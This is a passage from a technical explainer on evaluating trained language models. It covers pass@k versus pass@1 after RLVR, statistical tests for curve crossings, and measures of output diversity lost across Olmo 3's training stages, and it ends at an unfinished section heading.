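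None of these methods is complete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the patients a model fails do not always match the categories developers have on record. Automatic grouping usually relies on the network's internal representation of the images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a scanner produced the image, so the representation may omit them even if they cause errors. Chatbot developers face a similar difficulty with dialects, since users seldom state which one they speak.

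### Small groups and bad labels

Checking many groups produces false alarms. In the invented test above, group C's 8-point fall is a difference of four answers. If the before and after results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −27 to +11 points. Singling out the worst group makes false alarms more likely. If true accuracy were 60% in each of 20 groups of 50 items, the lowest of the 20 scores would still be about 47% on average, by chance.

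In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary image networks with pruned ones, in which a share of the weights had been set to zero to save memory. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.68% to 75.87%. But in 170 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed significantly more or less than it did overall. Some of these classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

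Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks of each kind, which makes the comparison much steadier than one based on a single pair. But they tested each class at the 5% level, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would look significant even if pruning affected all classes equally. The 170 classes are well above that number, and the 637 at 90% pruning are far above it. The 58 classes that changed when they only stored the weights less precisely, in 16-bit format, could nearly all be false alarms.

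They also asked 85 people to examine images on which the pruned and ordinary networks typically disagreed. For 20% of these images, the official label was wrong or the picture did not contain enough information to confirm it, compared with 9% of the other images. When the label is wrong, a network can lose points for giving the right answer. An apparent loss in a small group is therefore worth checking by hand before trying to repair it.

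Ryan and colleagues' dialect test shows how useful that can be. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 Chat at first seemed worse at the guessing game than its base model. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had started explaining its guesses and was hitting the 10-token limit. With 100 tokens and its proper chat format, it did better than the base model, and did best in American English.

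## Reasoning models that do better on one try and worse on many

RLVR improved Llama 3.2's answers to Ukrainian mathematics problems but made the model stop writing in Ukrainian. It can also raise a model's score with one try per problem while lowering its score with many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries.

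Researchers call these scores pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, both averaged over all problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time before training. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

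| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| pass@2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| pass@16 | 90.7% | 50.0% |

Pass@1 rises by 10 points because the gain on the first problem outweighs the loss on the second. With 16 tries, both versions almost certainly solve the first problem, so the new version's extra reliability there barely affects the score. The old version has an 81% chance of solving the second problem, while the new one cannot solve it.

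### Estimating pass@k

To measure pass@16, a researcher could sample 16 answers and check whether any of them is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to sample a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them consist only of wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

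Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula for a single problem would give only 67%. This shortcut gives too low a value on average, because pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens out, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The estimator above is unbiased because every group of five answers is a fair sample of five tries, so the share of all-wrong groups equals, on average, the true chance of failing five times.

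When k equals n, only one group of answers is possible, so a problem counts as solved if any answer is correct and unsolved otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the far end of their curves, where the starting models lead, is based on these all-or-nothing results.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used four public models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which were made by training Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) with GRPO. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of contest problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested models for coding and for mathematics with images. In all three fields, the starting model caught up with the trained model after tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points on the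 Minerva mathematics benchmark.

The trained models solved few problems that their starting models never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a coding benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones. In their comparison, a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model (distillation) did better than its base model at every number of tries tested.

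All the models in these tests have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models, whose developers train them for longer and on more varied tasks. Yue and colleagues' data also contain exceptions. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 olympiad problems with six RLVR algorithms, all six versions beat the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

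The length of training made a difference. These are the results for GRPO on 821 olympiad problems that the model had not seen:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

Two remedies did not solve the problem. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which should help preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, until its output was as varied as the base model's, but this helped only slightly.

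### Training that continues after the gains have stopped

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, studied the later stages of training more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each epoch. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

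Their explanation starts from how much a small improvement on one problem adds to its pass@k. The slope of the formula for pass@k is

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 256, the slope of pass@k with respect to the single-try success rate is about 198 for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries. For a problem that it solves once in eight tries, the slope is practically zero, because 256 tries would almost certainly include a correct answer. More training on that problem cannot extend what the model can solve, but it still changes the weights. The correct solutions that the model already favours appear most often among the eight answers sampled in training, so they get the most reinforcement.

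This narrowing does not lower pass@256 on the practised problem. The harm appears on other problems, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, and a method that becomes dominant on one can displace a rarer method that another needs. By the end of training, most of the practice was on problems that the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. Their share had grown from 16.0% to 64.3%.

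Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by training only on problems where none of the eight sampled answers was correct. This training could only make those wrong answers less likely, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256.

Stopping early is a simpler remedy. With a variant of RLVR that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for the base model, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points. These experiments used 7B-scale models and one training set, so the best stopping point will differ for other models and data.

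Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. Some of the new solutions could be luck, since a model with a constant 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and an appendix to the paper analyses this noise. The rise in pass@256 after training only on unsolved problems is better evidence, because it comes from comparing two models' totals and does not depend on picking out problems the base model happened to fail.

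### Right answers without right reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), the base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 tries on a set of probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark. The answers to those problems take only 30 different values, so picking one of the 30 at random on each try would score 98.7% after 128 tries.

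Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. On a harder version of one task, the base model led when τ was below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the base model answered 14.9% of the problems correctly at least a fifth of the time, compared with 22.7% for the model trained with GRPO.

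This measure does not settle the dispute, because whether training appears to help can depend on the threshold. In the invented two-problem test, Cover@0.05 falls from 100% to 50% after training, Cover@0.2 stays at 50%, and Cover@0.8 rises from zero to 50%. A high threshold excludes both lucky guesses and real solutions that the model finds only occasionally.

Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing the problems that were easiest to guess, they found at least one for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and for 4 of the trained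 model's 6.

It is hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is correct. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A strict marker would reject this solution, but a lenient one would accept it because the method is sound.

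Dragoi and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who consider the apparent decline of RLVR models an artefact of pass@k. They proposed CoT-Pass@k, which checks the reasoning as well as the answer. This could reverse a comparison if more of the base model's rare successes are due to luck, but a person or another model has to mark thousands of solutions.

### Whether longer training reverses the loss

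Some researchers argue that RLVR needs more training, not less. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that a model's range first shrinks and may later expand. They calculate how training is expected to change the score that determines a token's probability. Their result simplifies to

change in score ∝ probability of the token × (its advantage − average advantage)

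where the advantage measures how much better than average the answers containing that token do. A rare token hardly changes at first, even if it would lead to better answers, because its probability is close to zero. Meanwhile, a fairly good and common token grows quickly. Once the common token dominates, it sets the average and stops gaining. If the model then occasionally samples the better token, that token still beats the average and can begin to grow.

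This second stage occurs only if the rare token leads to correct answers more often than the common one, so a rare method that works equally well stays rare. The model must also sample the better token, which may take a very long time if the first stage has made that token even less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and Yue and colleagues for 450 steps, and both found only that the range of problems the model could solve shrank. Yao and colleagues could reply that both stopped too soon. ProRL, a 1.5B model, is a stronger test because its developers trained it for unusually long, on tasks from several fields, and reported that its range had expanded. But on a new set of competition mathematics problems, its starting model overtook it when each problem got enough tries. ProRL may still have gained range in fields other than mathematics.

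### Telling a real crossing from noise

The ProRL result comes from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, September 2026), a paper on how much evidence a crossing requires. The points on a pass@k curve are computed from the same answers, so they move together. If the base model solves three hard problems by luck, its score rises at every large k, and the crossing looks more convincing than it is. Separate error bars at each k don't account for this.

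Yang compares the two models problem by problem and averages the differences:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

To estimate how much D(k) could vary by chance, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number and repeats this 4,000 times. Within each repetition, a problem keeps the same random number at every k, so the simulated curves preserve how values at different k vary together. These curves give a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossing as real only if the entire band lies above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

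Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to fall behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B Qwen model passed the test, and only narrowly, as the top of its band fell below zero by less than a tenth of a point. After a correction for testing several models, none of the nine showed a reliable crossing.

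This does not refute Yue and colleagues. Half of Yang's problems came from MATH500, which Yue and colleagues had also used, but Yang did not retest these models on Minerva, where the 32B base model had led by about 9 points. With 1,000 problems, the test can also easily miss a small loss. For ProRL under the original settings, Yang estimates that the test had a 21% chance of detecting that the model fell behind at all, and about 8,000 problems would have raised this to 80%. Adding problems helps more than sampling more answers to the same ones, because the result depends on the few problems that one model solves and the other doesn't.

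The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the answers from one 1.5B starting model were incomplete, compared with 12.2% from DeepScaleR, its RLVR-trained version, and the curves did not cross. They crossed with 16,000 tokens, but the result was statistically reliable only with 32,000.

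Yang therefore assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that also appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. The starting models were already distilled reasoning models.

| Trained model | D(1), points | D(128), points | Reliable crossing | First k at which the starting model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes | between 11 and 61 |
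| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes | between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no | none up to 128 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no | not established |

So the crossing occurs, but not in every model. AceReason stayed ahead at every k up to 128. The two crossings are also small compared with the gains at k = 1.

### Problems that the trained model never solves

At k = 128, the difference between the models' scores is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total. ProRL gained about 11 of the 1,060 problems and lost 33, meaning that its starting model solved those 33 at least once in 128 tries and ProRL never did.

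Difficulty alone does not predict which problems a model stops solving. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Yang's estimates suggest that hard problems become easier on average, but a small minority become much harder.

Yang points out that removing the lost problems makes every crossing disappear. At k = 128 this has to happen, since only gains remain. Some losses may also be due to chance. A model with a constant success rate of 1 in 128 would fail all of a second set of 128 tries 37% of the time. Of the problems that the starting model had solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44% and DeepScaleR never solved 59%, so ProRL's figure in particular is not far above the 37% that chance could produce.

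Other checks show that many of the losses are real. In an earlier test of ProRL with a shorter limit, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 tries each. The model often repeated one wrong answer. On the 32,000-token test, the most common wrong answer made up more than half of all answers to the lost problems, compared with about a third for other hard problems. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by its starting model, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

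Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with four versions of GRPO and one of SFT, then tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 tries each. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and ended 10 to 17 problems behind. Only one of the crossings was statistically reliable, and at 4,096 tries the uncertainty band for each model's gap included zero. The SFT model stayed reliably ahead of the base model and finished with a lead of 24 problems. It had learned from reference solutions, which gave it a source of new methods that GRPO lacked.

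### The "no free lunch" theorem

In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claimed to settle the question with a proof. The proof treats a language model as a mixture of solution strategies, each with a weight, which the model applies to all problems alike. Its chance of solving problem x is

p(x) = sum over strategies j of (weight of j × chance that j solves x)

RLVR multiplies the weight of each strategy j by exp(τ × average success of j), where τ grows with training, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Strategies with higher average success gain weight at the expense of the others.

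The invented two-problem test fits this description. Suppose strategy A solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, while strategy B solves the second 30% of the time and never solves the first. A model that uses A two thirds of the time and B otherwise solves the first problem 60% of the time and the second 10%. Averaged over both problems, A succeeds 45% of the time and B 15%, so RLVR shifts the weight towards A. In the limit, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

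Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any update that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model to solve. The model's weights on the strategies add up to 1, so one strategy can gain weight only if another loses it, and the problems that depend on the losing strategy become harder. Preventing every such loss would also remove the whole gain in pass@1.

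The second result adds the assumption that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. RLVR then makes all those strategies less likely. The hardest problems determine pass@k when k is very large, so the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

Neither assumption has to hold. If strategy A also solved the second problem 30% of the time, switching completely to A would raise success on the first problem without lowering it on the second. Liu shows that such a switch can be harmless even when each strategy is the best on some problem. In one example, three strategies are each the best on one problem, but the third is nearly as good as the others on their own problems. Moving all the weight to the third raises average success without lowering success on any problem.

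A more basic restriction is that the proof assumes the strategies and their success rates stay fixed. A real model might learn to make fewer arithmetic mistakes, which would improve every strategy, or learn to combine two strategies into a new one. The proof excludes this kind of learning, so it cannot show that RLVR never adds ability. Liu tested the theorem on thousands of simulated cases but did not train a language model.

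The theorem is more useful for explaining how losses can arise. Liu also shows that in an idealised version of training with a separate set of weights for each problem, no problem would become harder. The loss therefore requires problems to share strategies, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation. AceReason may be a case where some problems became harder but the model does not fall behind when given many tries. It lost 14 of Yang's 1,060 problems but gained about 22, and it was still ahead at 128 tries. A crossing might appear at a larger k, but the theorem sets no upper limit on that k, so no finite test could rule one out.

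### When the loss matters

A user who wants a single answer depends on pass@1 and is usually better off with the trained model, as is someone who samples a few answers. Yang's band for DeepScaleR lies entirely above zero up to 10 tries.

The loss matters to a developer who samples many answers and can reliably pick out a correct one, for example by running tests on a program or checking a formal proof. Pass@k is the success rate when a perfect verifier chooses among k answers. Without a verifier, one correct answer among 128 is of little use, and a majority vote would discard it. A developer who has kept the starting model can also split the tries between the two versions, since each solves some problems the other misses.

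Rare solutions matter for further training too, because RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is less than 0.1%. Eight wrong answers give standard GRPO no signal, because none scores above the group's average. A developer planning another round of RLVR may therefore do better to continue from an earlier checkpoint, even if its pass@1 is slightly lower, or to add correct solutions from a stronger model first.

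## Where Olmo 3 lost the variety of its answers

Pass@k detects a loss of variety only if the loss makes the model miss a correct answer. A request for a story has no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the model's answers with each other. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released a checkpoint after every training stage, so they could look for the stage where the variety disappeared.

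### Three routes from one base model

The comparison covered 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model. The Think route trains a model to reason in writing before it answers. It starts with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct route trains a model to answer directly. It has the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Its six versions differ in their rewards or length of training.

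The 15 tasks included summaries, school mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Each task usually had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring variety, so their results cover only the final answers.

### Four measures of variety

Suppose a model gives four answers when asked whether schools should ban phones. Two favour a ban because phones distract pupils, and two oppose it because pupils need to reach their parents. All four are worded differently.

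EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) measures variety of wording. It counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the whole set of answers and divides by the number expected if every token were a random draw from the vocabulary. If the four answers contain 80 tokens, 60 of them distinct, the score for single tokens is about 0.75. The four answers would score high on EAD because they share few phrases, even though they express only two opinions.

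The SBERT score measures how much the answers vary in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, or list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. In the example, two of the six pairs agree and four disagree. If the similarity is 0.9 for pairs that agree and 0.6 for pairs that disagree, the average is 0.7 and the score is 0.3.

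NLI (natural language inference) measures whether answers contradict each other. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The pair's score is the first probability minus the second, and the measure is 1 minus the average pair score. It is near 0 if all the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. With a perfect classifier, the phone example would score 1 − (2 − 4)/6, or 1.33.

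The Vendi Score expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. It takes the table of all pairwise similarities, divides it by the number of answers and computes the eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

The score ranges from 1 for 16 identical answers to 16 for 16 completely unrelated ones. In the phone example, the eigenvalues are 0.775, 0.175, 0.025 and 0.025, so the score is about 2.0, which matches the two opinions. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from the same similarities as SBERT, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

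### The losses at each stage

The table shows the change in SBERT distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, the effective number for the final Think model's 16 answers was only 1.3.

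The averages for each stage hide large differences between tasks. For the Instruct models on GSM8K, SFT removed 39% of the base model's variety, DPO restored 21% and reinforcement learning removed another 37%. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, DPO caused most of the loss.

RL-Zero kept most of the variety, but it also changed the model much less, which makes variety easier to keep. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. One version trained longer on code was an exception. It solved 66.5% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first try, far more than the base model, and its answers were slightly more varied overall.

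### Better stories of fewer kinds

Story writing is the clearest example of how an average score can hide a loss of variety. GPT-4.1 mini judged each model's stories against the base model's.

| Model | Win rate over base | Effective number of stories | SBERT | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Think after SFT | 96.8% | 2.9 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Think, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
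| Instruct after SFT | 93.1% | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Instruct, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

A developer who tracked only the win rate would see a large improvement and miss the loss of variety. The model now writes a better story almost every time, but 16 requests produce the equivalent of 2.6 different stories, down from 6.9. Most of both changes had already happened by the end of SFT.

A developer who measured variety by counting distinct word sequences would be even more mistaken, because EAD more than tripled. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express similar content in varied words. That is probably part of the explanation, but EAD also drops when text repeats within a single story, which base models tend to produce at low sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the base model's EAD on stories from 0.23 to 0.36. Some of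 the increase during training may therefore come from less repetition within stories.

Some of the base model's 6.9 different stories may also be poor. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories for quality and variety. They rated the stories from one training method as relatively less varied than the automatic measure did, and the paper suggests that readers hesitate to call a set varied when its stories are poor. So readers might not find the base model's stories two and a half times as varied as the final models'.

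The NLI score for the Think model's stories fell only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.12. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the stories remain logically distinct, but it is weak evidence of variety. The measure compares sentences in the same position in each story, and the fifth sentences of two long stories are usually unrelated even if the plots are alike. Such pairs would produce a score near 1.

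### Why suspicion falls on the training data

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, so the training method alone cannot explain the losses. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training examples. The Think models were fine-tuned on the output of two related teacher models that write in similar ways, so SFT narrowed their range and left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct models had more variety after SFT, so DPO could remove more.

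This explanation is plausible, but the two routes are not independent. SFT for Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT stage, when average variety had already dropped to 38% of the base level. Training on the broader examples raised it to 62%, so the 38% loss in the table combines a steep fall with a partial recovery. This recovery is perhaps the best evidence that data matter, because the same method, SFT, first reduced variety and then restored some of it.

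Besides the number of teachers, the two sets of examples differ in content: the Think examples contain long written reasoning, while the Instruct examples leave it out and add calls to software functions. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw examples from several differently trained models, but they did not train any models to test this. Broader data may only delay the loss, since Instruct ended up with slightly less variety than Think.

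*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this more directly by changing the training examples for board games. It compared ordinary SFT with SFT on several optimal moves for each position. The extra moves preserved more variety at a similar level of play, but only partly prevented the narrowing. The games were small, and most of the tests used one family of models.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they reason in writing first. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer directly. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points. On 12 of the 15 tasks, variety rose only slightly, stayed about the same or fell, so written reasoning does not seem to cause the narrowing.

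They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's SBERT distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, the win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%, so bad summaries may account for much of the regained variety.

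### Removing errors or narrowing the choice

Losing variety does not harm the user if training has removed only bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this quality-control view to Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025). They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models are more varied when counting only high-quality outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this view on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They calculated the SBERT distance once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones alone. If training had only removed errors, the distance between correct answers would not change. The table gives both distances for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

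| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
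| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The quality-control view is right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about IFEval. On the other four tasks, removing errors accounts for 30% to 40% of the loss. (Karouzos and colleagues put the remaining share for MBPP at 38%, but their detailed results give 62%, so they may have swapped the two parts.)

The HumanEval result needs caution because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, and either figure leaves few correct programs to compare. On every task, the paper measures the distance between correct answers only on prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. For the base model, those tend to be the easier prompts, so the two models are compared on somewhat different sets of prompts.

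Not all variety among correct answers is useful. Two mathematics solutions may differ only in layout, or one may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Programs allow a better check because researchers can compare their structure directly. Among correct MBPP programs, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

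The finding by Shypula and colleagues can also be true, because the result depends on what one counts. With 16 tries per problem, the base model solved 14% of the HumanEval problems at least once and the Instruct model solved 98%. Someone who needs several working programs will get more variety from the Instruct model, simply because the base model hardly ever writes one that works. But on GSM8K, where the base model is right about half the time, its correct answers amount to 1.7 different solutions, compared with 1.3 for the Think model.

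Karouzos and colleagues could not split the loss in this way for stories or contested values, because no program can mark those answers as right or wrong. Other experiments suggest that answers can improve without becoming less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, models often lost more variety than their accuracy required.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to improve in both respects. During training, the model answered each prompt under six numbered roles, and a reward model scored the answers. An answer that passed a quality threshold earned more extra reward the more it differed from the most similar of the other five. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points.

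The training rewarded embedding distance, so the large gains the paper reports on similar measures partly reflect what the model was trained to do. The count of blue shades doesn't have this weakness. But the variety depends on giving the model different role numbers, so a user who sends the plain prompt gets its standard behaviour.

### What variety adds to a vote

Variety helps in majority voting, where a developer samples several answers to a problem and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting with 16 answers per problem raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points, reaching 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model's correct answers are so alike that extra samples add no independent information.

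The Think model also had little left to gain from voting. A vote can succeed only if at least one answer is correct, which was true for about 94% to 97% of the problems, depending on the model. Comparing two models that both had about 49% accuracy in algebra is more informative. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model but only 7 for the Think model with its reasoning switched off. Even in this comparison, the RL-Zero model had more room to improve, because it solved 79% of the problems at least once, compared with 68% for the Think model.

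A vote benefits more from scattered errors than from variety among correct solutions. That variety cannot help directly, since all correct solutions contribute the same final number. Suppose two models both have an average accuracy of 60%. The first solves every problem 60% of the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails, so a vote over 16 answers will almost always be right. The second solves 60% of the problems every time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, so a vote adds nothing.

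Voting can also lower accuracy, because it picks a model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered the final Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this drop to the collapse in variety, but voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%. A misconception can be the most common answer even when a model's answers are varied.

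### The same temperature for every model

Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all the models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. When they tested the base model at both temperatures, its average SBERT distance was 11% lower at 0.6. Sampling at 0.6 therefore slightly understates the base model's variety, but the difference is small next to the 62% drop during SFT.

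But a low temperature can also exaggerate the gap between models. Suppose the base model has two possible next tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.6, these become about 91% and 9%. If training has moved them to 95% and 5%, the same temperature turns them into 99.3% and 0.7%. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95%, which would exclude the rarer token in the trained model.

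They tested only the base model at the higher temperature, so the size of this effect on the trained models is unknown. The effect is unlikely to explain the whole loss of variety, because a higher temperature helped Yue and colleagues' RLVR model only slightly.

### What embeddings miss

The SBERT and Vendi results depend on one embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2. *emb-diversity* (2026) used the same model to compare about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance was almost identical, at 0.825 and 0.824. A second embedding model, designed to recognise style, gave 0.348 for the human essays and only 0.089 for the others. Measures based on meaning can therefore overlook a sharp narrowing of style. (The near-tie in meaning may partly reflect the mixture of topics, since essays on different subjects are far apart whoever writes them.)

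Embeddings are more reliable for comparing whole models or methods than for judging single sets of answers. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared embedding distances, word-sequence counts and ratings by a language model. Across 60 experimental conditions, the novelty scores from embeddings and from the language model had a rank correlation of 0.91, but agreement was weaker for individual outputs. The average losses of variety in Olmo 3 are therefore easier to trust than a difference on one prompt.

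### Similar losses in other models

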